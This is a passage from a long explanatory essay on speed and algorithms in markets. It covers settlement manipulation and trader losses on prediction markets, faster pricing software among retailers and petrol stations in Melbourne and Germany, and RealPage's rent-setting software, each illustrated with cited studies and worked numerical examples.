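A fast trader can also change the outcome. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the beginning. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin itself just before the end and push the price above where it started.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50 percent. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news would have moved the price permanently. The researchers classed the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual final imbalances, about 1,600, as manipulated. When one side had seemed at least 90 percent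 likely to win, a push against it reversed the result 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent without one.

They then sorted the accounts and calculated each group's average profit per five-minute period:

| Group | Accounts | Periods labelled manipulated | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$5,096 | +$6 |
| Market makers | 227 | −$381 | +$215 |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$4,715 | −$221 |

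In the manipulated periods, the suspects gained $8.2 million, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million, and market makers lost $0.6 million. In the paper's model, ordinary traders lose more than the manipulator gains because they also overpay the market maker, but here they lost less. These figures cover only Polymarket. A manipulator who buys Bitcoin at the end of a period and sells after the price falls back loses money on Binance, so the suspects' net gain was probably smaller.

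The total is also less certain than the price reversals. An account counts as a suspect if it traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Choosing accounts by their profits guarantees that they look profitable in those periods, and accounts that were merely lucky would tend to break even in the others. The suspects' near-zero earnings in other periods therefore do little to rule out luck.

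A rule change in August 2026 provides firmer evidence. Polymarket began settling these contracts on an average price, and within a week the average for the five-minute contract covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The excess imbalance fell from 30 percent in the months before the change to 13 percent, and the reversals disappeared. The earlier fifteen-minute contract had shown only a 7 percent increase. This harm depended more on the contract's design than on reaction time, since a person could place an order in the last ten seconds. But a program can do it every five minutes through the night, when fewer people are trading and the price is easier to move.

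### Luck, skill and one election

Fast accounts may win because they forecast better, and any account may win by luck. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) tests for skill among 13,241 Polymarket accounts that bet repeatedly on when events would happen. Of these, 7.8 percent made enough profit to pass a test that 5 percent should pass by luck. The researchers estimate that 1.4 to 3.8 percent were skilled.

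Among the more experienced accounts, those that passed the test posted the offer in 62 percent of their trading, compared with 36 percent for the others. Comparing people who post offers with people who accept them therefore partly compares good forecasters with poor ones.

Researchers still dispute whether success lasts. Akey and colleagues find that monthly performance persists modestly but warn that sample selection may explain this. For example, unsuccessful traders may leave, so the accounts with long records are the ones that did well early. Gómez-Cram and others identify a small group of traders with lasting skill, whose trades tend to precede more accurate prices.

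Luck can also affect everyone in a group at once. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used account data from Kalshi for the month before the 2024 US election:

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
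| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The loss in the table's first row is almost no evidence that slow traders lose to fast ones, because it mostly reflects how people with a single trade bet on the election. In the main presidential contracts, they put 72.6 percent of their money on Kamala Harris, whose contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month. Of every $100, only $27.40 went on Donald Trump, at about 60 cents, and paid back roughly $46. That is a loss of 54 percent, nearly all of the loss in the table. If Harris had won, the same bets would have gained about 80 percent.

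The other rows are harder to dismiss, but they also cover a single election. The return is profit divided by all the dollars traded, which makes frequent traders' losses look smaller. Someone who trades $100 fifty times and loses 1.6 percent each time has lost $80, but their return by this measure is −1.6 percent.

Profits from betting on the 2026 midterm elections were also very unequal. The top 1 percent of Polymarket accounts took 91 percent of the profits, about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Hundreds of races are a better test than one, though results in the same election tend to be correlated.

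### Fees, long shots and optimism

Fees made up a large part of individuals' losses in Taiwan and India, but they cannot fully explain losses on Polymarket, where many markets charged none. The five-minute Bitcoin contract did charge fees, with a highest rate between 1.5 and 2 percent, so frequent betting could become expensive even without a faster opponent.

People also lose by overpaying for unlikely outcomes, a habit economists have documented at racetracks for more than 70 years. Losing users on Polymarket trade much more often at prices below 10 cents or above 90 cents, according to a paper by Akey and colleagues quoted in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

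Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used the same data to calculate what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market settled. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. Long shots lost money for buyers at every level of experience and in markets without reported fees. They also lost money for buyers who posted their own offers and waited, so reacting faster or avoiding the spread would not have been enough to prevent those buyers' losses.

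The size of the bias is uncertain. A few events attracted large sums, and the margin of error for the 19.3-cent loss includes zero. Grouping related contracts by event and weighting each event equally produces a gain of 4.1 cents per dollar on long shots. Sports contracts showed no such bias. Overpaying for long shots probably explains some people's losses, but the pattern is too inconsistent to explain everyone's.

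Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. They found that in contracts about one person or company, people who accept offers pay too much for YES at every price, not only on long shots. Traders who post offers won on 63.4 percent of these contracts, gaining 16.34 cents on each win and losing 23.13 cents on each loss, for an average profit of 1.91 cents. Their profit was 0.82 cents in contracts about the economy or asset prices, where buyers judged the odds better.

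The larger profit came from the markets with more informed traders, where standard theory predicts that anyone who posts offers will do worse. One contract was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a student party, fraternity brothers bet on NO, and the price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. Traders who had sold NO to them lost money, but across many such contracts the optimists who bought YES paid more than enough to cover these losses.

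The profit goes to whoever holds the posted offer when the event is decided. Kalshi attributes only about 5 percent of matched bids to large institutional market makers and the rest to more than 2,000 smaller ones, some of them individuals, so a slow person can share in the profit. But the profit figures are averages for everyone who posts offers. They may hide a transfer from slow providers to fast ones, who can cancel their offers as soon as a group of traders starts buying.

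### When is an account a bot?

The label "bot" is based on the number of trades, so it could include a person who bets compulsively on basketball and makes 1,000 trades in a year. A program that waits for one mispriced contract a week would be counted as a person. One trader can also own several accounts, perhaps with opposite positions, and so appear as both a winner and a loser.

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* shows that frequent traders have mixed results. Pew followed almost 12,000 accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. The typical user lost less than $2. Eleven percent made at least 1,000 trades, so the rule would count all of them as bots. The typical account in this group lost about $140, and 33 percent lost more than $1,000, while 27 percent gained that much. Bots can make money as a group even if most people who trade as often lose money.

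Errors about which trader accepted an offer would be more damaging, since the comparison between winners and losers depends on identifying that trader. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) finds that the trade direction inferred from Polymarket's public data feed agrees with the blockchain about 59 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Akey and colleagues avoid this problem by taking both sides of each trade from the blockchain.

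### What people would have lost anyway

If all the bot-like accounts left Polymarket, the remaining users would trade only with each other, so their losses as a group would be zero before fees. That doesn't mean the bots cost them $131 million, because without the bots' standing offers, many trades would not happen or would happen at worse prices. Slower professionals might also take over the same business, as institutions did in Taiwan. People who overpay for long shots would still lose money to better forecasters among the remaining users.

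Account records alone can't show how large these effects would be. Kalshi's account data could help if they covered a period when official market makers entered some contracts before others, as in Dalen's research design. Without such data, the closest comparison is with what people lose on other bets. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that ordinary users often lose more than they would in traditional gambling. A Citizens report comparing Kalshi with sports betting apps reached a similar conclusion, which Kalshi disputes. But a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* found that Polymarket users lose at roughly the same rate as online gamblers at traditional sportsbooks.

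If that is right, someone who moves a betting budget from a sportsbook to Polymarket loses about as much as before, but to market makers instead of the bookmaker. The loss is new for someone who would otherwise have kept the money in a savings account, whether a fast program or a patient person takes the other side of the trade.

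## Pricing software in online shops and petrol stations

On an exchange, a fast trader profits from a slow one by accepting its stale offer. A fast shop instead gains by changing its own price before a slow rival can respond, and the rival may gain too, at the buyers' expense.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows how this can happen without any agreement between the shops, even if the fast shop's software only partly matches its rival's price cuts.

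### Why a slow shop cuts its price less

The following example is theirs, with dollar amounts added. Two shops sell the same allergy tablets, which cost each of them $10 a pack. There are 200 buyers, and each finds one shop slightly more convenient than the other. If m₁ and m₂ are the shops' markups in dollars, the first shop sells

q₁ = 100 × (1 − m₁ + m₂)

packs a week, and the same formula with the markups swapped gives the second shop's sales. At equal prices each sells 100 packs, and a shop that charges 10 cents less than its rival sells 10 more.

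Suppose both shops set their prices at the same time once a week. Each treats the other's price as fixed and chooses the markup that maximizes its profit. For the first shop, that markup is (1 + m₂)/2, and for the second it is (1 + m₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each markup is $1, so both shops charge $11.

Now suppose the second shop buys software that can change its price at any time. Its most profitable markup is still (1 + m₁)/2, so it follows every 10-cent cut with a 5-cent cut of its own. The first shop knows this, and its sales are now

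q₁ = 100 × (1 − m₁ + (1 + m₁)/2) = 100 × (1.5 − m₁/2).

A 10-cent cut brings in 5 more buyers instead of 10. The first shop's best markup is therefore $1.50, and the software responds with $1.25.

| | Same speed | Second shop reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | $11.00 | $11.50 |
| Fast shop's price | $11.00 | $11.25 |
| Slow shop's sales | 100 | 75 |
| Fast shop's sales | 100 | 125 |
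| Slow shop's profit | $100.00 | $112.50 |
| Fast shop's profit | $100.00 | $156.25 |

Almost all of the harm is a transfer from the buyers to the two shops, which receive the extra $68.75 that the buyers pay in total. The buyers also lose about $3 worth of convenience, because 25 of them switch to the shop that suits them less to save 25 cents.

The size of the fast shop's lead matters here, unlike in the model of races on exchanges. If half of the week's buyers arrive before the software can react, the prices are $11.20 and $11.10. Unlike a trading firm, the slow shop also has no reason to buy equally fast software. It earns $108 in this case, but would earn only $100 if it matched its rival's speed and the two went back to setting prices simultaneously.

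Equal speed doesn't guarantee competitive prices, though. Suppose each shop commits its software to a rule that sets its markup at $1 plus a third of its rival's. Both markups settle at $1.50, which is what a cartel would choose, and neither shop can gain by changing its own rule, even though nothing in the rule looks like a threat. Brown and MacKay also prove that such simple rules can support almost any pair of prices, not just the cartel's. When they simulated firms that experimented with these rules, prices tended to end up above the competitive level.

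Real pricing rules can be much cruder. In 2011, one bookseller on Amazon set its price for a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the price of the book reached nearly $24 million.

### Hourly prices from five retailers

To check whether large shops differ in how fast they change prices, Brown and MacKay recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy medicine every hour from April 2018 to October 2019. The sellers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which the study labels A to E without saying which is which. Two changed prices at all hours of the week, one between 3 and 6 in the morning, and the other two just after midnight on Sunday.

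The figures below come from the paper's 2021 version. The last two columns show simulated effects relative to a market in which all five retailers set prices at the same time.

| Retailer | Price updates | Price compared with A | Effect of unequal speed on price | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | | +4.5% | +22.0% |
| B | Within the hour | +6.6% | +10.1% | +6.4% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% | +5.1% | +11.1% |
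| D | Weekly | +28% | +1.9% | +4.5% |
| E | Weekly | +33% | +1.7% | +3.8% |

The fast retailers also seem to watch the slow ones. When D changed the price of a product, A made 0.8 more changes to its own price for that product over the next three days than it otherwise would have, an increase of 13 percent. B made 0.3 more, an increase of 34 percent. The extra changes came only after D's, which suggests that A and B were reacting to D's price rather than to some event that affected all three. But the test counts price increases and cuts alike, so it doesn't show that the fast retailers were undercutting.

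For the simulation, Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the retailers' relative prices and to market shares estimated from Google searches. They calculated what the same retailers would charge if all five set prices simultaneously. By this estimate, differences in speed raise average prices by 5.2 percent and the retailers' total profits by 9.6 percent. Buyers' gains from shopping fall by 4.1 percent, while the number of packs sold falls by only 0.9 percent. If the same effect applied to everything these retailers sell online in personal care, it would cost buyers about $300 million a year.

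The lower prices at fast retailers don't prove the theory, because the simulation suggests that most of the gap has another cause. If all five retailers set prices simultaneously, E would still charge 36 percent more than A, slightly more than the 32 percent simulated with unequal speeds. In the fitted model, D and E charge more mainly because many of their customers don't consider shopping anywhere else. Speed explains most of the smaller gap between A and B. Brown and MacKay also compared packs of different sizes to check whether shipping costs could be responsible, and found that they were not a main cause.

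The 5.2 percent figure is probably too high if the fast retailers react as slowly as the data suggest. The simulation assumes that they respond before a slower rival has sold much at its new price, but most of the extra changes took two or three days to appear. With a delay of two or three days each week, the slow shop in the two-shop example would charge between $11.24 and $11.31 instead of $11.50.

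### A petrol chain that lost sight of its rivals' prices

An antitrust settlement in Australia came close to directly testing the theory, because it slowed down one large seller but not its rivals. Melbourne's five main petrol retailers subscribed to Informed Sources, a service that showed each of them the others' prices at every station, updated every 15 or 30 minutes. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission alleged that the retailers used it to propose price increases to one another and to punish those that didn't follow. In settlements reached in December 2015, Coles, the largest, agreed to give up the service for five years, while the other four kept it.

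Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that price competition then weakened. Coles changed its prices much less often and set them higher, so its rivals could raise theirs and still be cheaper. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), margins, the gap between the pump price and the retailer's costs, rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre at Coles and by 3.4 cents at its rivals. Coles' market share fell by 33 percent, while its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45 percent. Coles' daily profit rose by 4 percent, compared with 38 to 77 percent for the others. Together the retailers gained about A$33 million a year.

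This is much stronger evidence than the price gaps between online retailers, because the same companies were selling the same fuel before and after the settlement. The pattern also matches the two-shop example, in which the slow shop charges more, loses a quarter of its sales and still makes slightly more profit. The settlement took away Coles' information rather than its software, but the comparison still holds because a retailer can't respond quickly to a price cut it can't see.

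Giving every retailer fast data doesn't necessarily protect drivers. In another Melbourne study, covering seven years of prices, Byrne found that retailers used the service to coordinate, which raised margins by about 30 percent, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. The settlement may therefore have replaced one way of keeping prices high with another. The University of Liverpool reports that early follow-up work suggests cutting off more than one retailer from the service as a possible remedy. That could disrupt coordination without leaving a single slow seller for everyone else to follow.

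### Algorithmic coercion

In the two-shop example, the fast shop sets whatever price is most profitable given its rival's price. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, find that if a fast seller also committed its software to a rule designed to push up the rival's price, it could raise prices about as far as a cartel would. This holds even though the rival considers only its profit in the current period.

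Their example uses a different demand formula, in which some people stop buying as prices rise. Multiplied by 100, each seller's sales are

100 × (1 − 0.75 × own markup + 0.5 × rival's markup).

The last column of the table, calculated from this formula, is the difference between what the goods are worth to buyers and what buyers pay, assuming the goods cost nothing to produce.

| | Fast seller's markup | Slow seller's markup | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit | Buyers' gain |
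|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | $1.00 | $1.00 | $75 | $75 | $225 |
| Fast seller only reacts | $1.05 | $1.14 | $82 | $76 | $211 |
| Coercion | $1.93 | $2.15 | $121 | $76 | $98 |
| Cartel | $2.00 | $2.00 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The fast seller coerces the slow seller by programming its software to charge $1.93 as long as the slow seller charges $2.15, and to undercut it at any other price. The slow seller's best alternative is to charge $1.14. The software then immediately drops to $1.05, and the slow seller earns $76, the same as at $2.15. It therefore gains nothing by changing its price, even though at $2.15 it sells only about 35 units, less than half of what it would sell in ordinary competition.

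The fast seller also has to resist cutting its price. With the rival at $2.15, it could drop to $1.38 and earn about $144 instead of $121 for as long as the rival kept its price there. A rival that expected this would never charge $2.15. The scheme therefore works only if the fast seller rarely reprograms its software, which is realistic, since companies that sell such software advertise that users can "set it and forget it". The second row of the table shows the result when the seller is fast but lacks this commitment.

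The slow seller can end up at the coercive prices without knowing about the software. If it tries a lower price, the software lowers its price too, so few new customers arrive, and the seller concludes that its customers don't care much about price. In Brown and MacKay's simulations, a seller that learns from its own results in this way quickly reaches the coercive prices.

All of this is theoretical, and the $98 in the table also assumes that the software reacts instantly and that its owner almost never changes the rule. When the owner fully commits to the rule, the slow seller's price exceeds the cartel level only if the software can respond for more than about 80 percent of the time between the rival's price changes. MacKay told WTOP, in *What's 'algorithmic coercion'*, that the research did not explore which companies use the practice, though he thought online retail and petrol were possible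 examples. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon automatically reacts to other online retailers' price changes, but reacting is only part of what coercion requires.

Competition law may do little to restrict such a rule. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) points out that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start the harm without the coordination between firms that collusion requires.

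### Software at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the best-known field study of pricing software, covers petrol stations in Germany. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel with an app. The database also gives software a complete record of rivals' prices. Software that learns from past sales became widely available to the stations in 2017.

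No public record shows which stations bought the pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), by two of the four researchers, describes the method used for the accepted paper. They tracked how many times a day each station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

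Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a manager who buys new software may be better at the job in other ways or may be responding to a change in the neighbourhood. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an instrument. A brand's headquarters can subsidize the software or train station managers to use it, and its decision to do so shouldn't depend on the circumstances of one station.

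Petrol stations that adopted pricing software raised their margins by about 15 percent on average, but margins did not rise at stations without a competitor nearby. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimate that increase at almost 40 percent, compared with places where no station adopted it.

These percentages have changed between versions of the study. The 2020 draft reported increases of 9 percent on average and 28 percent in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software. The January 2021 draft raised the two-station figure to 38 percent. In a 2024 talk for MSI, a marketing research institute, Ershov gave a figure of 30 percent for places with two or three stations. The pattern across types of market has stayed the same in every revision, so it is more reliable than any one of the numbers.

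A large percentage increase in the margin raises the pump price by only a small percentage. The 2021 draft implies an ordinary margin of roughly 8.5 cents a litre. At that margin, a 15 percent increase costs a driver about 65 cents on a 50-litre tank, and a 40 percent increase costs €1.70.

### Better forecasts, learned restraint or something else

Stations with no competitors gained nothing on average from adopting the software, and in the 2021 draft their highest prices fell after adoption. Better demand forecasts, which could let a station charge more on a sunny holiday weekend, would help these stations too, so this is good evidence that forecasting doesn't fully explain the higher margins elsewhere. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers counted a station as a monopoly if it was the only one in its postcode, and a driver can easily cross into the next postcode. Better forecasts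 may also be worth more to a station whose customers can go elsewhere.

Better demand forecasting can lower prices. Assad and colleagues cite theoretical work by Miklós-Thal and Tucker in which a firm that can predict high demand has more reason to undercut its rivals at those times, and this undercutting breaks down high prices that would otherwise have lasted. In other markets, better forecasting lets firms coordinate where they couldn't before.

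Another possibility is that the programs learned to avoid price wars. In computer simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices in competition with each other. Each program tried different prices and came to favour those that had earned the most. The programs weren't designed to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the higher price, which made undercutting unprofitable.

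Two findings from Germany fit this explanation. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. After adoption, stations were also more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with one of their own, but they responded to price increases as before. However, a hand-written rule could also match price cuts, and managers may have needed a year to trust the software. Nobody outside the software companies knows exactly how their programs work. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, it could also have coordinated their prices directly, as renters have alleged of shared software for landlords.

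The instrument also has a weakness, because a brand that encourages its stations to adopt software may change other things at the same time, such as its loyalty program or how much freedom station managers have. If those changes raised margins, the estimated effect of the software would include the increase. Such changes could also cause the breaks in pricing behaviour used to identify adopters. It is harder to see why they would raise margins only where every competitor had adopted.

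That last result seems to contradict Brown and MacKay's theory, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices. The reason may be that German stations without the software could still look up their rivals' prices in the public database and change their own several times a day, so a single adopter was only slightly faster. Coles could respond much less easily once it had lost its data, and its slowness alone was enough to raise margins across Melbourne.

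### One price increase a day

If fast price changes hurt buyers, a government might try to slow all sellers down. Germany did so on April 1, 2026, when a new rule limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, at noon. Before that, prices had typically risen seven or eight times a day.

The early results were disappointing for drivers. Margins on petrol rose by about six cents a litre, according to DICE's *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule* (2026), which reports a study of about 15,000 stations by two German economic research institutes. Small chains and independent stations raised their margins the most. The rule may have made stations more cautious about cutting prices, because a station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until noon the next day. Stations may also have set higher prices in case wholesale prices rose overnight.

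The study covers only about two weeks before and after the change, during a war that had driven up oil prices. Petrol prices had been slow to follow, so some of the increase in margins might have happened anyway. DICE calls the effect on diesel unclear for similar reasons. The result is also weak evidence about batch auctions for shares, because the noon rule only limits when a station may raise its price.

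### How the cost is divided

Buyers pay for nearly all of the fast sellers' gain. Slow shops mostly don't lose money to faster rivals, unlike slow traders who post offers on an exchange. Coles' profit rose slightly, the simulated profits of the two weekly retailers rose by about 4 percent, and the coerced seller in the theoretical example earned a dollar more than it would have in ordinary competition. Slow shops do lose customers, though, which could hurt a shop that needs high sales to cover its rent.

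Which buyers bear more of the cost depends on why they use a slow shop. In the two-shop example, the slow shop's price rises by 50 cents and the fast shop's by 25, so the people who stay with the slow shop are hurt most. The simulation of the five retailers gives the opposite result. D and E already charge high prices to customers who rarely look elsewhere, and are little affected by what faster rivals do. At those percentages, unequal speed adds about 30 cents to an $18 pack from a weekly retailer and about 56 cents to a $13 pack from the fastest one.

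Not comparing prices costs shoppers more than any retailer's pricing software does. In an interview for WOUB's *Online pricing algorithms are gaming the system* (2022), MacKay reported finding the same 15 tablets that morning for $12.99 at Amazon, $15.69 at Target and $17.99 at Walgreens. Buying from Amazon instead of Walgreens would save $5, many times the estimated effect of retailers' unequal pricing speed on the price at either shop.

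Comparing prices helps much less when every nearby seller has raised them. In a German town with two stations that both use the software, a driver can still choose the cheaper one, but the margin at both is likely to be higher than before. Under the noon rule, prices tend to be below the daily average in the morning and above it from noon until the evening, so a driver who can fill up before work avoids part of the increase, while one who runs low in the afternoon pays more.

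## Rent-setting software and what tenants pay

The pricing programs at German petrol stations reacted to prices that anyone could look up. A company that sells rent-setting software can affect competition more directly, because it receives unpublished data from many competing landlords and recommends rents to all of them.

RealPage's main products of this kind are YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management. They draw on data from the software landlords use to run their buildings, which records applications, new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, describes how competing landlords supply these data daily. RealPage trains a pricing model on the data and feeds current figures into it. The model then recommends a rent for each floor plan or apartment.

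Managers can accept, change or ignore the software's recommendations. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a report that managers accept 80 to 90 percent of recommendations. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed landlords to accept them automatically, and that anyone who refused had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter more than competitors' rents, and that it uses the pooled data to estimate how strongly tenants respond to price. When one building raises its rent, some of its tenants move next door, but they have fewer places to go if every building that uses the software raises its rent too. Software that calculated tenants' weaker response to a shared increase would recommend higher rents, even if the landlords never spoke to each other.

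### Lower rents in a recession, higher rents in a recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, sales announcements and social media to work out when each management company adopted the software. They matched these dates with yearly rents and occupancy at 37,216 apartment buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, companies that used the software managed 34 percent of the apartments.

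The software could simply help each landlord respond to demand. A landlord without it may be slow to notice a recession, leaving its rent too high and its apartments empty, and may then charge too little in a recovery. Landlords who priced as one firm, by contrast, would have no reason to undercut their neighbours in a recession.

In 2009, rents at buildings that used the software were almost 4 percent lower than at similar buildings in the same city. By 2015, they were 2.7 percent higher, and occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to demand, but the higher rents in 2015 fit either explanation.

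The size of the 2009 effect is much less certain than its direction. Another method predicts adoption from the software's popularity in the other cities where a building's manager operates, and it gives a reduction of about 16 percent. In the main estimate, occupancy rose by 0.4 percentage points that year, too little to distinguish from chance.

### Higher rents and more empty apartments

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for joint pricing by comparing neighbourhoods. YieldStar's main competitor was Lease Rent Options (LRO) until RealPage bought LRO in December 2017. When YieldStar's share of a neighbourhood's apartments was 10 percentage points higher, rents at YieldStar buildings were about 0.4 percent higher and occupancy was 0.4 points lower. For the same difference in LRO's share, rents at LRO buildings were 0.7 percent higher and occupancy was 0.6 points lower. For buildings using either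 program, the share of apartments using the other made no clear difference.

Strong demand would have raised both rents and occupancy, so it can't explain this pattern. Landlords who act together can accept more empty apartments in return for higher rents, but higher running costs could produce the same pattern. When the researchers compared buildings only within smaller areas, YieldStar's effect on rents halved and was no longer statistically significant.

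### Testing whether landlords price as one firm

The next step was to model how renters choose housing, using data from ten cities between 2009 and 2019. In the model, renters weigh the rent against the number of bedrooms and the building's age and quality, and their preferences vary with income, age and household size. A building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. Of those who leave, 21 percent move to another building in the data set and 79 percent move to housing outside it, such as a house or a small building.

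Calder-Wang and Kim could use these responses to calculate the markup that landlords would choose separately and the markup they would choose together. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of what an apartment costs to run, and the test is which estimate makes more sense.

Suppose two identical apartments each cost $1,250 a month to run. One rents for $1,800 and has few neighbours that use the same software. The other rents for $1,825 and has many. If landlords price separately, the markup should be $550 in both places, which implies costs of $1,250 and $1,275, even though the apartments are identical. If the software's users price together, the markups should be $550 and $575, which implies that both apartments cost $1,250. The test favours whichever assumption implies costs that don't depend on who the competitors are.

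A score above 1.96 favours joint pricing by the usual statistical standard. For the years before RealPage bought LRO, the score was 2.82 for users of RealPage's own software and 2.21 for users of LRO. (The paper's text gives 2.93 and 2.67, also above 1.96.) The score for joint pricing between the two groups was only 0.46.

The test compares two explanations, and both could be wrong, as with any structural model. It also can't show how joint pricing came about. RealPage might have programmed it, but a statistical mistake could have a similar effect. Rents tend to be high when demand is strong, so an analysis that doesn't account for demand would underestimate how much high rents deter tenants, and the software would recommend raising them. Calder-Wang and Kim say that their results cannot establish whether anyone broke the law.

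### $25 or $53 a month

The paper, dated February 18, 2026, estimates that joint pricing added an average of $24.90 a month to the markup on each apartment in 2019. Calder-Wang and Kim gave the figure as $53 six days later, in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference.

The two figures differ because they are based on different assumptions about who prices together. The lower figure treats users of YieldStar and LRO as two separate groups, even after the merger. The paper's hypothetical markup for a merged RealPage that coordinates all its customers is $53.10, which matches the figure in the slides.

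Joint pricing pays because some of the tenants who leave one building move to another in the group. If all the buildings earn a similar margin, then

extra markup = s × m

where m is the monthly margin on an occupied apartment and s is the share of departing tenants who stay within the group. Suppose m is $600. If 4 in 100 departing tenants stay within the group, the extra markup is $24. If a merger doubles the size of the group and 9 in 100 now stay, it is $54.

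The $25 figure has better support. RealPage has said the two programs did not share a database, and the test for full joint pricing among all its customers in 2018 and 2019 gave an inconclusive score of 1.48. Lower degrees of coordination passed the test, so the data don't rule out some joint pricing across the merged company.

Both figures are averages for 2019. In a quarter of the local markets, the lower estimate was below $9 a month, and in another quarter it was above $37. RealPage's published usage figures imply about 4.2 million apartments nationwide. At $24.90 a month each, the total is $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion.

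### The White House estimate

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the cost to tenants at $70 a month for each apartment whose landlord used RealPage's software.

| Extra cost per month | Year of rents | Share of rent | Who prices together | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2019 | 1.4% | YieldStar users and LRO users, separately | $1.3 billion |
| $53 | 2019 | 3.0% | All RealPage customers | $2.7 billion |
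| $70 | 2023 | 4% | Users of YieldStar or its successor and LRO users, separately | $3.8 billion |

The Council assumed joint pricing based on a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, so the $70 is not independent evidence of it. The Council also took two numbers from that draft, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief*. A building that alone raises its rent by 1 percent loses 4.79 percent of its tenants, but if all apartment buildings raise rents by 1 percent, they lose only 1.93 percent. The Council assumed that the losses of a group of buildings that price jointly fall linearly from the first number to the second as the group's share of the city's apartments grows.

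Suppose one program sets rents for 20 percent of a city's apartments and the rent is $1,900. Together, the landlords using it would lose 4.22 percent of their tenants for each 1 percent increase in rent. By the Council's formula, their rent would be $68 higher than if they set prices separately.

The rise in rents from 2019 to 2023 explains only a small part of the gap between $25 and $70. The Council's two numbers imply that about 60 percent of tenants who leave one apartment building move to another. The direct estimate in the 2026 paper is 21 percent. If that is closer to the truth, landlords who price together keep far fewer departing tenants than the Council assumed, and $70 is too high. But the paper's updated versions of the two numbers, 3.26 and 1.30, also imply 60 percent, which conflicts with its direct estimate.

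### Sharing information without colluding

Landlords who learn more about demand may change their rents even if each still acts alone. If pooled data show that people are moving to a city, every landlord has a reason to charge more, and the increases may look coordinated.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate this effect from collusion. They ask what running costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord acted in its own interest, whatever information the landlords had. If no plausible costs could, the rents would need another explanation, such as landlords expecting retaliation if they undercut one another. The study is a preliminary draft from January 2026, and its abstract reports no estimate of either effect. It matters for the $25 figure mainly because some of what looks like joint pricing could come from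 better information.

### When neighbouring buildings are full

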